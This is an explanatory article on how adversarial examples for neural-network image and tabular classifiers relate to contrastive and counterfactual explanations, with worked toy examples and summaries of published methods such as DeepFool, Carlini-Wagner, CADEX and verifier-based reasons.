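# Adversarial Examples as Contrast Cases for Explaining Neural-Network Classifications

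## Explaining one classification by comparison

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class name, such as "panda" or "ostrich". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and store the result in a very large number of weights. Nobody can read the reasons for a decision from those weights. One way to explain a single decision without examining them is to give the network a second input and compare its label with the original's.

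Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced pairs of this sort in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, while studying how networks fail. They randomly picked photographs that AlexNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, labelled correctly, and slightly altered the pixels of each one. The altered photographs look the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled every altered one shown in the paper an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

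Anyone who sees such a pair will ask why the network classified the altered picture as "ostrich" rather than giving it the same label as the original. The pair is part of the answer, since the difference between the two pictures was enough to change the label, but people can't see that difference.

### Scores, labels and distances

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score as its label. With only two classes, one score and a threshold are enough. Each input corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per feature, so a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 grey pixels has 784 coordinates. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes.

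The distance between two inputs depends partly on how we choose to measure it. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and it favours small changes spread over many features. Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of the changes and tends to leave most features unchanged. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, show how much this choice can affect an explanation. They trained a small network to predict the first-year grades of law students from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race, then looked for the nearest input with an exactly average prediction. One student, predicted to do slightly better than average, had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the nearest input had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When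 the researchers scaled each change by the spread of that feature in the data, the nearest input had a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. Both searches used the same network and student, and both left race unchanged, but the first result suggests that the prediction depended on grades and the second that it depended on the exam.

A contrast case is an input shown beside the original to explain the network's label by comparison. A different-label case is an input as close as possible to the original that the network labels differently. A same-label case is an input as far as possible from the original that the network labels the same, usually under further constraints. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people would still give it the same label, but the network gives it a different one.

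The ostrich photographs are adversarial examples, and to the extent that the search found the smallest change that works, they are also different-label cases. Unlike a different-label case, which depends only on the network, an adversarial example also depends on what people would call the picture.

The alteration also has to be a particular one. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes to handwritten digits with random noise roughly sixteen times as strong. None of the adversarial digits received the right label, but about half of the noisy ones did, even though the noise left them hardly readable.

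### Fact, foil and difference

The usual justification for explaining by comparison comes from philosophy. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton points out that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?". The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative that did not happen. A cause can explain the fact against one foil but not against another. For example, a drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than last year, but it will not explain why India has a famine when a neighbour with the same drought does not. India's failure to store grain might explain that difference.

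Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Suppose Smith has paresis, a disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis, but not if Jones had it too, even though it caused Smith's paresis either way. The reasoning resembles Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that differ only in one circumstance and the effect.

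Lipton adds that we would ideally compare an instance with itself, such as Smith with the disease and Smith as he would have been without it. We cannot observe the second Smith, so we use Jones in his place. This obstacle largely disappears with a classifier, because anyone who can run the network can run it again on an altered copy of the same input. In this respect, a different-label case is closer to Lipton's ideal experiment than any comparison of two patients.

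Two of the difficulties Lipton discusses remain, however. First, fact and foil usually differ in several ways at once, and he leaves open how an explanation should treat these differences. An altered photograph, for example, may differ from the original in thousands of pixels. Second, he grants that it is often indeterminate what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. The same is true here, since a great many inputs would have received the other label. Asking for the nearest one forces a single answer, which therefore depends heavily on how distance is measured.

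Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought these ideas to computer scientists in a review drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. He concludes that people ask why one event happened instead of another, and that they often leave the other event, the foil, unspoken. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean rather than leave it shut, open the window, or let Michael open it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

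Miller's example of a classifier is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Its choice of "spider" rather than "beetle" for a picture can be explained by saying that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. The foil here is the other label, "beetle". Miller uses "counterfactual" for a change to the cause, which here would be the same animal with six legs. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often confuse the two. The distinction does blur when there are only two classes, because there is just one other label to ask about. ImageNet classifiers have a thousand classes, so someone has to choose the foil, as the researchers did when they set "ostrich" as the target.

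A contrastive question can sometimes be answered without a second input. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) answered such questions about image classifiers with heat maps laid over the original picture. For "why spoonbill?" the map covered the bird's body. For "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" it covered the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. With a contrast case, the viewer would instead be shown another picture, one that the network labels "flamingo", and left to find the difference.

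According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber reject the claim that every why-question has an implicit foil. They hold that some questions are about a plain fact, and that answering them requires giving the unbroken chain of causes behind it. In their account, people ask plain questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something has surprised them. If that is right, contrast cases suit a person who expected another label but explain little to someone who wants to know how the network works in general.

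### Two lines of research

Research on adversarial examples began with a concern about reliability. Many machine-learning methods rely on the assumption that a tiny change to an image will not change its predicted class. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial examples", showed that this assumption fails for deep networks. They also found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on a separate set of examples, so the errors could not be accidents of a single training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) interpreted such results as suggesting that even very accurate classifiers do not learn the concepts that determine the correct label. More recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studied the type of network most closely associated with images.

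Lawyers were debating whether the European Union's data-protection regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and companies had reasons not to reveal how their systems work. Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed telling the person what would have had to differ for the decision to change. For example, a bank might write that it refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which uses a different-label case to explain a decision. It is meant to help people understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without needing to know how the model works inside. The idea of the smallest change comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed statements about what would have happened by looking at the "closest possible world". In machine learning,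 Martens and Provost had already used a similar approach to explain why a classifier marked a web page as "adult", by finding words whose removal would change the label.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, observes that research on counterfactual explanations and research on adversarial examples solve the same optimisation problem, which balances closeness to the original input against reaching the desired label. In his loan example, one applicant learns that she would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one outstanding loan fewer. Another gets the loan by claiming to own two more pets than she does. Most people would call the first change advice and the second a trick, but both are small changes to the model's input that turn a refusal into an approval.

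Wachter and colleagues knew of the connection, which made them cautious about images. They suspected that barely perceptible alterations change the classification because the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real images. A useful counterfactual has to describe a world that is both possible and close to the actual one, and they thought researchers needed a better account of what natural images are before relying on counterfactuals to explain image labels.

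### A toy classifier

A very small classifier makes it possible to check every claim by hand. Let an input have three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, each between 0 and 10, and let the score be

3*a* + 0*b* + 4*c* − 5.

The label is positive if the score is above 0 and negative otherwise. The original input, (3, 2, 2), has a score of 9 + 0 + 8 − 5 = 12, so its label is positive. The decision boundary is the plane 3*a* + 4*c* = 5.

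We can find an input with a different label by trial and error. Lowering only *c* to 0 reduces the score to 4, and lowering only *a* to 0 reduces it to 3, so the label stays positive in both cases. Changing *b* has no effect. Flipping the label therefore requires changing at least two features. The input (1, 2, 0) has a score of −2 and a negative label, at a Manhattan distance of 4 from the original. It is not the nearest input with a negative label, but it is good enough for the comparison.

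Raising *b* to its maximum gives an input with the same label, (3, 10, 2). It lies at a distance of 8, twice as far away, and its score is still exactly 12. Someone who saw only these inputs and their labels might guess that *a* and *c* matter to the classifier and *b* does not.

This simple formula leaves out the curved boundaries of real networks, but adversarial examples do not depend on that curvature. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average distortion needed to make digit classifiers misclassify every training image. It was 0.062 for a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums like the one above, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers.

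### What the evidence has to answer

In the toy case, the formula confirms the guess about *b*. A real network has no such formula to consult, so it is unclear whether the pair shows what the network uses. A pair can correctly show the labels the network gives two inputs and still suggest a false account of how the network treats other inputs. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation reflects what the network uses.

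People also need to understand how the two inputs in a pair differ. Anyone can see that *a* fell from 3 to 1. But the survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), which includes adversarial examples among the methods for interpreting networks, lists as a disadvantage that the added noise has no clear meaning to a human viewer.

The pair should also be tested for usefulness, because a person may see the difference and still be no better at predicting the network's next label or noticing when it is wrong. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) distinguish between testing whether an explanation reflects the model, testing whether people find it useful, and running trials where it will be used, such as measuring patient survival in a hospital. They found that such trials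 were rare in their field. They also note that explanations that are easier to understand may reflect the model less well, so a good result on one kind of test cannot be assumed to carry over to the others.

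## What changing an input can prove

If an investigator changes one part of an input, keeps the rest fixed and gets a different score from the network, the edit must have caused the difference. A trained classifier normally returns the same score for the same input, so one run of each version is enough.

The conclusion is certain, but it holds only for the output we measured and the values the other inputs had. In the toy classifier, lowering *c* to 0 on its own left the label positive but removed two thirds of the score. The same change flips the label once *a* is down to 1.

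### Covering part of a picture

With images, the simplest version of the experiment is occlusion. The investigator covers a small square of the picture with a grey patch, records the score, and repeats this at new positions until the patch has covered the whole picture. The results form a map of how far the score fell at each position. The map depends on the size of the patch, and it can miss evidence that appears in two places, because the patch always leaves one copy uncovered.

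Fong and Vedaldi proposed in 2017 to learn the covered region instead. An optimiser searches for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the class score, and this region can take the shape of the evidence. But searching over all possible masks is similar to searching for adversarial examples. It can produce a speckled mask that lowers the score without covering any recognisable part of the picture, so Fong and Vedaldi favoured smooth, compact masks.

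Both methods have to fill the covered region with something, since a network needs a value for every pixel. In the toy classifier, the effect of "removing" *c* depends heavily on the value that replaces it. If we set *c* to 0, the score falls from 12 to 4. If we set it to 5, the middle of its range, the score rises to 24.

A real classifier can behave this way. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, trained a classifier made of decision trees to tell genuine handwritten digits from digits produced by a generative network. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels at the edge of the image, which genuine digits rarely have. For one genuine 6, changing a single edge pixel was often enough to turn the label from "real" to "fake". A grey patch at the edge of that image could therefore flip the label by adding a feature typical of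 fakes. A black patch in the same place would change nothing, because the border is already black, so the border would look irrelevant.

Other replacements have their own side effects. Blurring removes detail but keeps colour and rough shape. A fill from a generative model looks natural, but the result then depends on what the model generates. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, similarly object that altering images with a generative model means using one opaque model to explain another, which makes it hard to tell which of the two a given change reflects. An occlusion result compares the original content with one particular substitute, so another substitute may give a different result.

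### Why changing one thing at a time misleads

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" whenever (A and B) or C holds, and all three are true of the input. If we switch off only A or only B, C still produces a "yes". If we switch off only C, A and B together still produce it. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though these three features alone determine the answer.

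A sufficient reason is a minimal set of features that, held fixed, guarantees the label whatever the other features are. In this example, the sufficient reasons are {A, B} and {C}. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features whose change, with all others fixed, can change the label. Here, the contrastive reasons are {A, C} and {B, C}. A set is minimal if we cannot drop any feature from it, so {A, B} is minimal even though {C} is smaller.

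Sufficient and contrastive reasons determine each other. The contrastive reason {A, C} shares A with the sufficient reason {A, B} and C with the other sufficient reason, {C}. A set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection is a hitting set of that collection. The contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and vice versa.

If changing a set of features leaves at least one sufficient reason intact, that reason still guarantees the label. If the set includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason, the features that stay fixed do not contain a sufficient reason, so some setting of the others must produce a different label.

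The toy classifier's score is at least 4 whenever *a* is 3, and at least 3 whenever *c* is 2. Its sufficient reasons for the input (3, 2, 2) are therefore {*a*} and {*c*}, and its only contrastive reason is {*a*, *c*}. Feature *b* appears in none of these reasons. Since their definitions cover every possible input, this proves that *b* is irrelevant, which the few altered inputs we tried earlier only suggested.

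Ignatiev and colleagues proved this duality for the classification of a single input in 2020, drawing on Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. It follows that changing one feature can flip the label only if that feature belongs to every sufficient reason. If a network has two sufficient reasons for a label and they share no features, changing a single feature will not reveal either one.

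Their experiments also show how many reasons one decision can have. Again using tree-based classifiers, they listed every reason for every input in six tabular datasets. The average input had about two sufficient reasons and two contrastive ones in a lending dataset, but 59 sufficient and 67 contrastive reasons in a dataset of German credit applicants. An applicant who is shown one altered application with a different outcome may learn only one of the contrastive reasons.

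The theorem covers only the question "why not some other label?". If there are many classes and the person asks about a particular foil, such as "beetle", the hitting-set relation no longer applies. For that case the researchers describe a separate procedure, which lets all the features vary so that the label can be "beetle", then returns them to their original values one by one as long as "beetle" remains possible.

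### An earlier theorem about whole classifiers

A year earlier, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) published a similar-sounding theorem in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, but it concerns the classifier as a whole rather than a particular input. They define an explanation of a label as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees that label for every input that has those values. A counterexample is a minimal set of values that guarantees some other label.

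One of their examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table. One explanation of "will wait" is that the restaurant has some patrons and the estimated wait is not over an hour. One counterexample is that the restaurant is expensive and is either empty or full, which conflicts with the explanation over the number of patrons. According to the theorem, every explanation conflicts with every counterexample in at least one feature. Otherwise a single input could match both, and the classifier would have to give it two labels.

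To get from there to an adversarial example, the researchers take a particular input, find the counterexample closest to it, and copy the remaining values from the input. They define an adversarial example as the nearest input with another label, regardless of what people would call it. The theorem therefore gives an input with a different label, which may or may not be an adversarial example in the stricter sense.

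In a small demonstration, researchers trained a network to tell 5 from 6 using images whose pixels were either black or white. They then let just 20 pixels vary in one image of a 5. If any one of those pixels stayed black, the network was guaranteed to answer "5". It answered "6" only when all 20 were white, so a patch that whitened 19 of them would not have changed the label. The researchers had picked these pixels because they expected them to be crucial for telling the two digits apart, and a person might well also read the image as a 6 once all 20 were white.

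### Reasons with a guarantee

Establishing a sufficient reason requires ruling out a flip for every setting of the other features. Trying every setting is impossible, but a robustness verifier can rule out flips by calculation. Given an input, a list of features that may vary and a limit on how far each may move, it computes a lower bound on the gap between the current label's score and the highest rival score. If that bound is above zero, no permitted change can flip the label.

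If the bound is too loose to show whether the classification can flip, the verifier uses adversarial-example methods to search for a flip and splits the problem into cases. These networks consist largely of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so each unit gives two cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units, and verifiers often reach a time limit without an answer.

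A simple procedure uses such a verifier to find sufficient reasons. It starts with every feature fixed at its original value, frees one, and checks whether the label can now change. If the label can change, that feature is fixed again permanently; otherwise, it stays free. The procedure repeats this check for each remaining feature, leaving the already freed features free. The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason.

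The order of testing determines which reason the procedure finds. In the example of (A and B) or C, testing A, then B, then C leaves only C fixed, while testing C first leaves A and B fixed. Each failed check also produces an altered input with a different label.

*VeriX* (2022) states that the resulting set of features is sufficient if the verifier never reports a wrong proof. If the verifier also finds a proof whenever one exists, the set is minimal. Computing the set takes one check per feature.

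These guarantees hold only within the distance limit. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) show in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* that the hitting-set relation still holds under such a limit, and that the features changed in any label-flipping input within it include a contrastive reason. But the reasons depend on the limit. For example, if each feature of the toy input can change by at most 1, the score cannot fall below 5, so there is no contrastive reason and the empty set is sufficient.

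Computing time is the main obstacle. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that earlier work could find minimal sufficient reasons only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. On larger networks the verifier repeatedly runs out of time, and the usual procedure then counts every undecided pixel as part of the reason. The paper's method puts undecided pixels in a separate category and lets them vary while it tests the rest, which makes it easier to find an actual flip in the classification. The paper compares the two procedures on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with a limit of 60 seconds per check.

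| Network | Images | Usual procedure, per image | New procedure, per image | Pixels for which the new procedure found a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 25,000 units | MNIST | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | 160 |
| about 25,000 units | CIFAR-10 | 150 minutes | 19 minutes | 210 |
| about 230,000 units | MNIST | 239 minutes | 74 minutes | 207 |
| about 230,000 units | CIFAR-10 | 425 minutes | 109 minutes | 467 |

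The usual procedure found no flip in any of these four settings, despite hours of computing. The averages are based on ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger. Both networks were also specially trained to be easy to verify, so the times are weak evidence of how long ordinary networks of the same size would take.

The sufficient reasons are also large. For the bigger network on MNIST, they contained an average of 457 of the 784 pixels, too many to tell a reader much. The researchers argue that the subset with proven flips is more useful, and for one digit they show that it points to a recognisable change of shape.

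Izza and Marques-Silva had the same difficulty. With 30 checks running in parallel, their program took about 16 minutes per image on their largest MNIST network, while a plain binary search did not finish within four hours. The reasons their program found for that network averaged 572 pixels. *FAME* (2026) handles a ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, by using approximate bounds throughout. It reports the first guaranteed reasons of this approximate kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. These reasons may be larger than necessary, but the method includes a way to measure by how much.

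### What must be present and what must be absent

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, gave up the guarantee to gain speed. They borrowed the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The symptoms present are pertinent positives, and the missing sputum and chills are pertinent negatives. For an image of a digit, the pertinent positive is a small part of the strokes that receives the same label on its own. The pertinent negative is a small addition that would change the label and so must be absent.

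The search for a pertinent negative starts from the original image *x* and looks for an addition δ that minimises

*c* · *f*(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖*x* + δ − AE(*x* + δ)‖₂².

Here *f*(δ) is the original label's score minus the highest score of any other label, both computed for the altered image. It falls as another label's score rises relative to the original's, until that label leads by a chosen margin, and then stays constant. The next two terms measure the size of the addition by Manhattan distance and squared Euclidean distance.

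In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. After training on digits, it rebuilds other images badly, so this term penalises additions that make the image look less like a digit. The constants *c*, β and γ set the weight of each part.

The search for a pertinent positive has the same form, except that δ is a piece of the original strokes. The network receives that piece alone on a black background, and *f* changes sign so that the original label must score highest. Both searches use a gradient method. Attacks on classifiers use very similar objectives, but they may add and remove ink at the same time, while a pertinent negative may only add it and a pertinent positive may only remove it.

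The researchers tried the method on a network that labelled 99.4% of MNIST test digits correctly. For one 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have changed the label to "5", and for a 4, it was a line that would have changed the label to "9". These additions are easy to interpret, and occlusion with a black patch could not have found them because the pixels they would fill are already black.

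The positives were less clear. Without the autoencoder, a small part of the tail was enough for the network to label an image "2". With the autoencoder, the method highlighted a thicker tail and much of the curve. The second explanation is more plausible because it looks more like a 2, but it is less minimal. It contains all the pixels of the first, so the extra ones were not needed for the label.

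For the same reason, the claim that these pixels are "necessary and sufficient" goes too far. The test shows that the label stays the same when every other pixel is black. For these pixels to be sufficient, the label would have to stay the same whatever values the other pixels took, and nobody checked that. Black is a sensible stand-in for "absent" in a picture of white ink on a black background. For colour photographs, the researchers suggest using the most common pixel value, which brings back the problem of choosing a replacement. The MNIST evidence is also limited to selected digits that the researchers inspected themselves.

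### From sufficient regions to altered scans

Kelly and colleagues use sufficient regions to build different-label cases. In the medical problem they consider, a classifier labels a brain scan "no tumour", and a clinician wants to know what would have changed the label to "tumour". Masking such a scan does not help much, because there is no detected tumour to cover or uncover. Kelly and colleagues therefore start with other scans that the classifier has labelled "tumour".

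For each of those scans, the program ReX divides the picture into four parts and covers them in every combination with a fixed value, typically zero. It finds which combinations of visible parts keep the label, divides those parts further, and repeats the process from many different starting divisions. Pixels that often appear in these combinations rank highly, and ReX adds pixels from the top of the ranking until they suffice for the label. A stricter "complete" explanation must also change the label when its pixels are covered and the rest of the scan stays visible. Both kinds of explanation are sufficient only relative to one replacement value, so they are weaker than sufficient reasons.

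To alter a "no tumour" scan, the method finds the most similar "tumour" scan and collects the brightness values in that scan's explanation. It places a small rectangle on the "no tumour" scan, by default where the other scan's abnormality lies, and shifts the brightness of each pixel inside it one step towards the nearest collected value. Then it queries the classifier. If the label stays the same, the method takes longer steps, and if that fails, it enlarges the rectangle. It stops when the label changes or the scan differs too much from the original. If the label has changed, it then smooths the edges of the altered patch.

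The researchers tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative. A test succeeded if the label changed and the altered image stayed within a set distance of the original. With distance calculated by one common measure of visual similarity, the variant with complete explanations succeeded on 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images within 0.48. Two generative methods did worse when only small changes were allowed. On the skin images, they did better than this variant when larger changes were allowed, partly because they replaced the lesion.

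The method has an advantage for checking a classifier because there is no second trained model between the clinician and the result. But the claim that every change traces back to causal evidence needs qualifying, because the method copies brightness values into a different scan without the pattern in which they were arranged. The only direct evidence that these values matter in the new scan is the final query, which would be equally good evidence for any other alteration that flipped the label.

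The measure of success has a similar weakness. An adversarial example would score extremely well because it changes the label at a very small distance from the original input. Kelly and colleagues accept that the label may flip because of a change no doctor would call disease, and they consider exposing such flips the purpose of an audit. They leave the question of whether clinicians can use the images for that to future work.

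## How similar inputs with different labels are found

Kelly and colleagues alter a scan in small steps and query the classifier after each one, which works even without access to the network's weights. A search that uses the weights can be much faster. The gradient of a score lists how quickly the score changes as each input value increases, and a program can compute it in one backward pass through the network. The program can then change every pixel at once, in the direction that moves the score most.

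Attackers and explainers can both use this search because, as Freiesleben observed, they are solving the same problem. Versions of the search differ in how they measure distance and how much they change the classifier's score.

### The shared objective

Wachter and colleagues look for the input *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *s*)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *f* is the score, *s* is the score they want to reach, and *d* is the distance from the original input *x*. They raise the weight λ until the score is close enough to *s*. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, attach the weight to the distance instead:

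(*f*(*x*′) − *s*)² + λ*d*(*x*, *x*′).

In this form, a small λ favours reaching the target score and a large λ favours staying close to the original.

Carlini and Wagner published one of the best-known attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017). It minimises *c*·ℓ(*x*′) + *d*(*x*, *x*′) while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. The term ℓ is the gap between the highest score of any other label and the target label's score. Once the target label's score is at least as high as every other label's, ℓ is zero and only the distance *d* contributes to the sum.

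DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, searches directly for the smallest change that flips the label, so there is no weight to choose.

We can solve all three by hand for the toy classifier. Its weight vector is *w* = (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and the original input (3, 2, 2) has a score of 12. Moving against *w* lowers the score by 5 per unit of distance, and no other direction lowers it faster, so reaching a score of 0 takes a distance of at least 12/5 = 2.4. The nearest point on the decision boundary is (1.56, 2, 0.08), which has a negative label because the classifier counts a score of exactly 0 as negative. Feature *b* stays at 2 because its weight is 0.

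DeepFool reaches this point in one step when the score is linear, because its change is then −*f*(*x*)*w*/‖*w*‖², where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. For a curved score, it replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary of that approximation, and repeats. For example, if the score for a single feature *x* is *x*² − 4 and the original input is 4, the boundary is at 2 and the first three steps lead to 2.5, 2.05 and 2.0006. A small overshoot then carries the input across the boundary. On a network with many features, DeepFool finds a nearby point with another label, but not necessarily the nearest one.

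The version with a penalty behaves differently. Let *d* be the squared Euclidean distance. The best change must be a multiple of *w*, because a sideways move adds distance without changing the score. If we write the change as *tw*, the objective becomes

(*t*‖*w*‖² − (*s* − *f*(*x*)))² + λ*t*²‖*w*‖².

Setting its derivative to zero gives the change

δ = (*s* − *f*(*x*))*w* / (λ + ‖*w*‖²).

With a target score of 0 and λ = 25, this moves the toy input to (2.28, 2, 1.04) and only halves its score, to 6. With λ = 1, the score is still 0.46. The score approaches 0 as λ does, but it stays above 0 for every positive λ, so the label never flips. The usual fix is to set the target score slightly past the boundary. With a target score of −1, any positive λ below about 2.08 makes the label negative.

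Carlini and Wagner's term ℓ avoids this shortfall. The gradient of the squared term shrinks as the score nears its target, so the distance penalty always stops the input before the score gets there. The gradient of ℓ stays at full strength until the labels' scores are equal. On the toy classifier, any *c* of at least 0.48 brings the input exactly to the boundary, and a smaller *c* leaves it short.

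### When an explanation and an attack coincide

Pawelczyk and colleagues used such formulas to find when the two kinds of method return the same input. They assume that the score is linear near the original and both methods use Euclidean distance. As λ tends to 0, the counterfactual explanation then approaches DeepFool's adversarial example if the target score is 0. It also approaches Carlini and Wagner's example if *c* has the matching value, which is 0.48 for the toy input.

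The 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues gives a different condition, λ = ‖*w*‖²/(‖*w*‖² − 1). Its proof drops a factor of 1/λ, and the condition contradicts the paper's formula for the change. On the toy classifier, the condition gives λ = 25/24, which leaves the score at 0.48 and the label positive. The version published in 2022 uses the limit. Both versions describe λ as increasing until the score reaches its target, but λ has to decrease because it multiplies the distance.

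For other values of λ, the paper derives an upper limit on the distance between an explanation and an attack, and no pair in the experiments exceeded it. That is weak evidence when λ is small, because the limit can be very loose. On the toy classifier with λ = 1, the limit is 57.6, more than three times the diagonal of the input space (17.3), while the counterfactual and DeepFool's example are 0.09 apart.

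Pawelczyk and colleagues compared explanations with attacks directly. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, and a small neural network on each of three tabular datasets, which contain census records, data on criminal defendants, and German credit applications. For every test input, they ranked the features by how the explanation changed them, did the same for the attack, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The average correlation between Wachter and colleagues' method and the two attacks ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 across the datasets and classifiers.

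These results cover tables with a modest number of columns, and the researchers let every feature change to make the comparison fair. They used Euclidean distance throughout, although Wachter and colleagues had recommended a scaled Manhattan distance because it leaves most features unchanged. The similarity is therefore greatest when explanations are allowed to change many features, which makes them harder to read.

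### Limiting which features may change

*Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (Moore, Hammerla and Watkins, 2019) keeps the attack but adds firm rules about which features can change and in which direction. Its method, CADEX, computes the gradient at the original input and ranks the features by the size of their gradient entries. It lets only the top few change, say three or five, and holds the rest fixed for the whole search. A domain expert can also rule out directions, so that a bank never tells an applicant to become younger or have fewer children.

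Categorical features need extra handling because they cannot take fractional values. CADEX lets the numbers that encode a category take fractional values during the search, and switches to another category once that category's number passes a threshold. It tests the label only on a version of the input with one category per categorical feature and whole numbers. Skipping the top-ranked features and starting from the next ones gives alternative explanations. Moore and colleagues used this method to produce ten explanations for each applicant in the training set of the German credit data.

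In the toy classifier, CADEX fails if only one feature may change. It picks *c*, which has the largest weight, but the only contrastive reason is {*a*, *c*}. It succeeds when two features may change. On a nonlinear network, CADEX can also pick the wrong features because it picks them only once, using the gradient at the original input, and a feature that matters little there may matter a lot later in the search.

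People choose both the limit on the number of changes and the ban on lowering someone's age. The classifier may well give a better score to a younger applicant, but an explanation that follows these rules will not show this.

### Why the answer for images is often invisible

Allowing only five pixels to change would rarely produce a readable picture. When every pixel can change, the label can again switch to "ostrich" through changes too small to see, because tiny changes across many pixels can add up to a large change in the network's output.

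Suppose a photograph has 150,528 values, from 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Suppose also that the score is linear, every weight is 0.01 in size, and the current label leads by 10. Changing every value by about 0.0066 in the right direction removes the lead. Each value then changes by less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, and the whole image moves a Euclidean distance of 2.6. Changing 1,000 of the values by 0.5 each would be obvious, but it would move the image a distance of 15.8 and remove at most half the lead. A search for the smallest change by Euclidean distance will therefore find the faint one.

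Equally small random changes would mostly cancel out and move the score by only about 0.03. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they compared adversarial changes with much stronger noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued in 2014 that, in general, a nearly linear score in a space with very many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples.

In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) trained an ordinary network to find lung nodules in chest X-rays. A change to an X-ray that was too faint to see produced a completely different output. The altered pixels did not line up with the regions that two popular heat-map methods had marked as important. The two heat maps and the altered pixels thus give three explanations of one decision. Only the pixel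 changes demonstrably change the output, and a doctor cannot see them.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of what people mean by a small change. Most remedies add a second model that has learned what real images look like. For each remedy, it matters how much of the final image comes from that second model.

### Searching among a generative model's codes

A search can also use the two halves of an autoencoder separately. The encoder turns an image or a table row into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image or row. In a variational autoencoder trained on faces, nearly every list decodes to something like a face. The search can therefore change the list and give the decoded result to the classifier. It mostly cannot add faint noise, because the decoder has not learned to produce it.

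Revise (Joshi and colleagues, 2019) follows the gradient through the classifier and the decoder back to the list of numbers that encodes the input. C-CHVAE (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2020) needs no gradient. It encodes the original input, samples random lists within a small radius of the encoded one, decodes them, and widens the radius until the classifier gives one of the decoded inputs a different label. Protected features, such as age, can stay fixed.

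Research on attacks had already produced a method almost the same as C-CHVAE. In 2018, Zhao, Dua and Singh proposed searching a generative model's codes for "natural" adversarial examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the two methods have identical objectives if no features are protected and both use the same encoder and decoder. In their experiments, the two methods' feature rankings had average correlations between 0.90 and 1.00, partly because both used the encoder and decoder of the same trained model.

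Average correlations between methods that search codes and methods that search the input directly ranged from 0.44 to 0.86. The classifier and the original input were the same, so restricting the search to decoded inputs changed which features the explanation highlighted.

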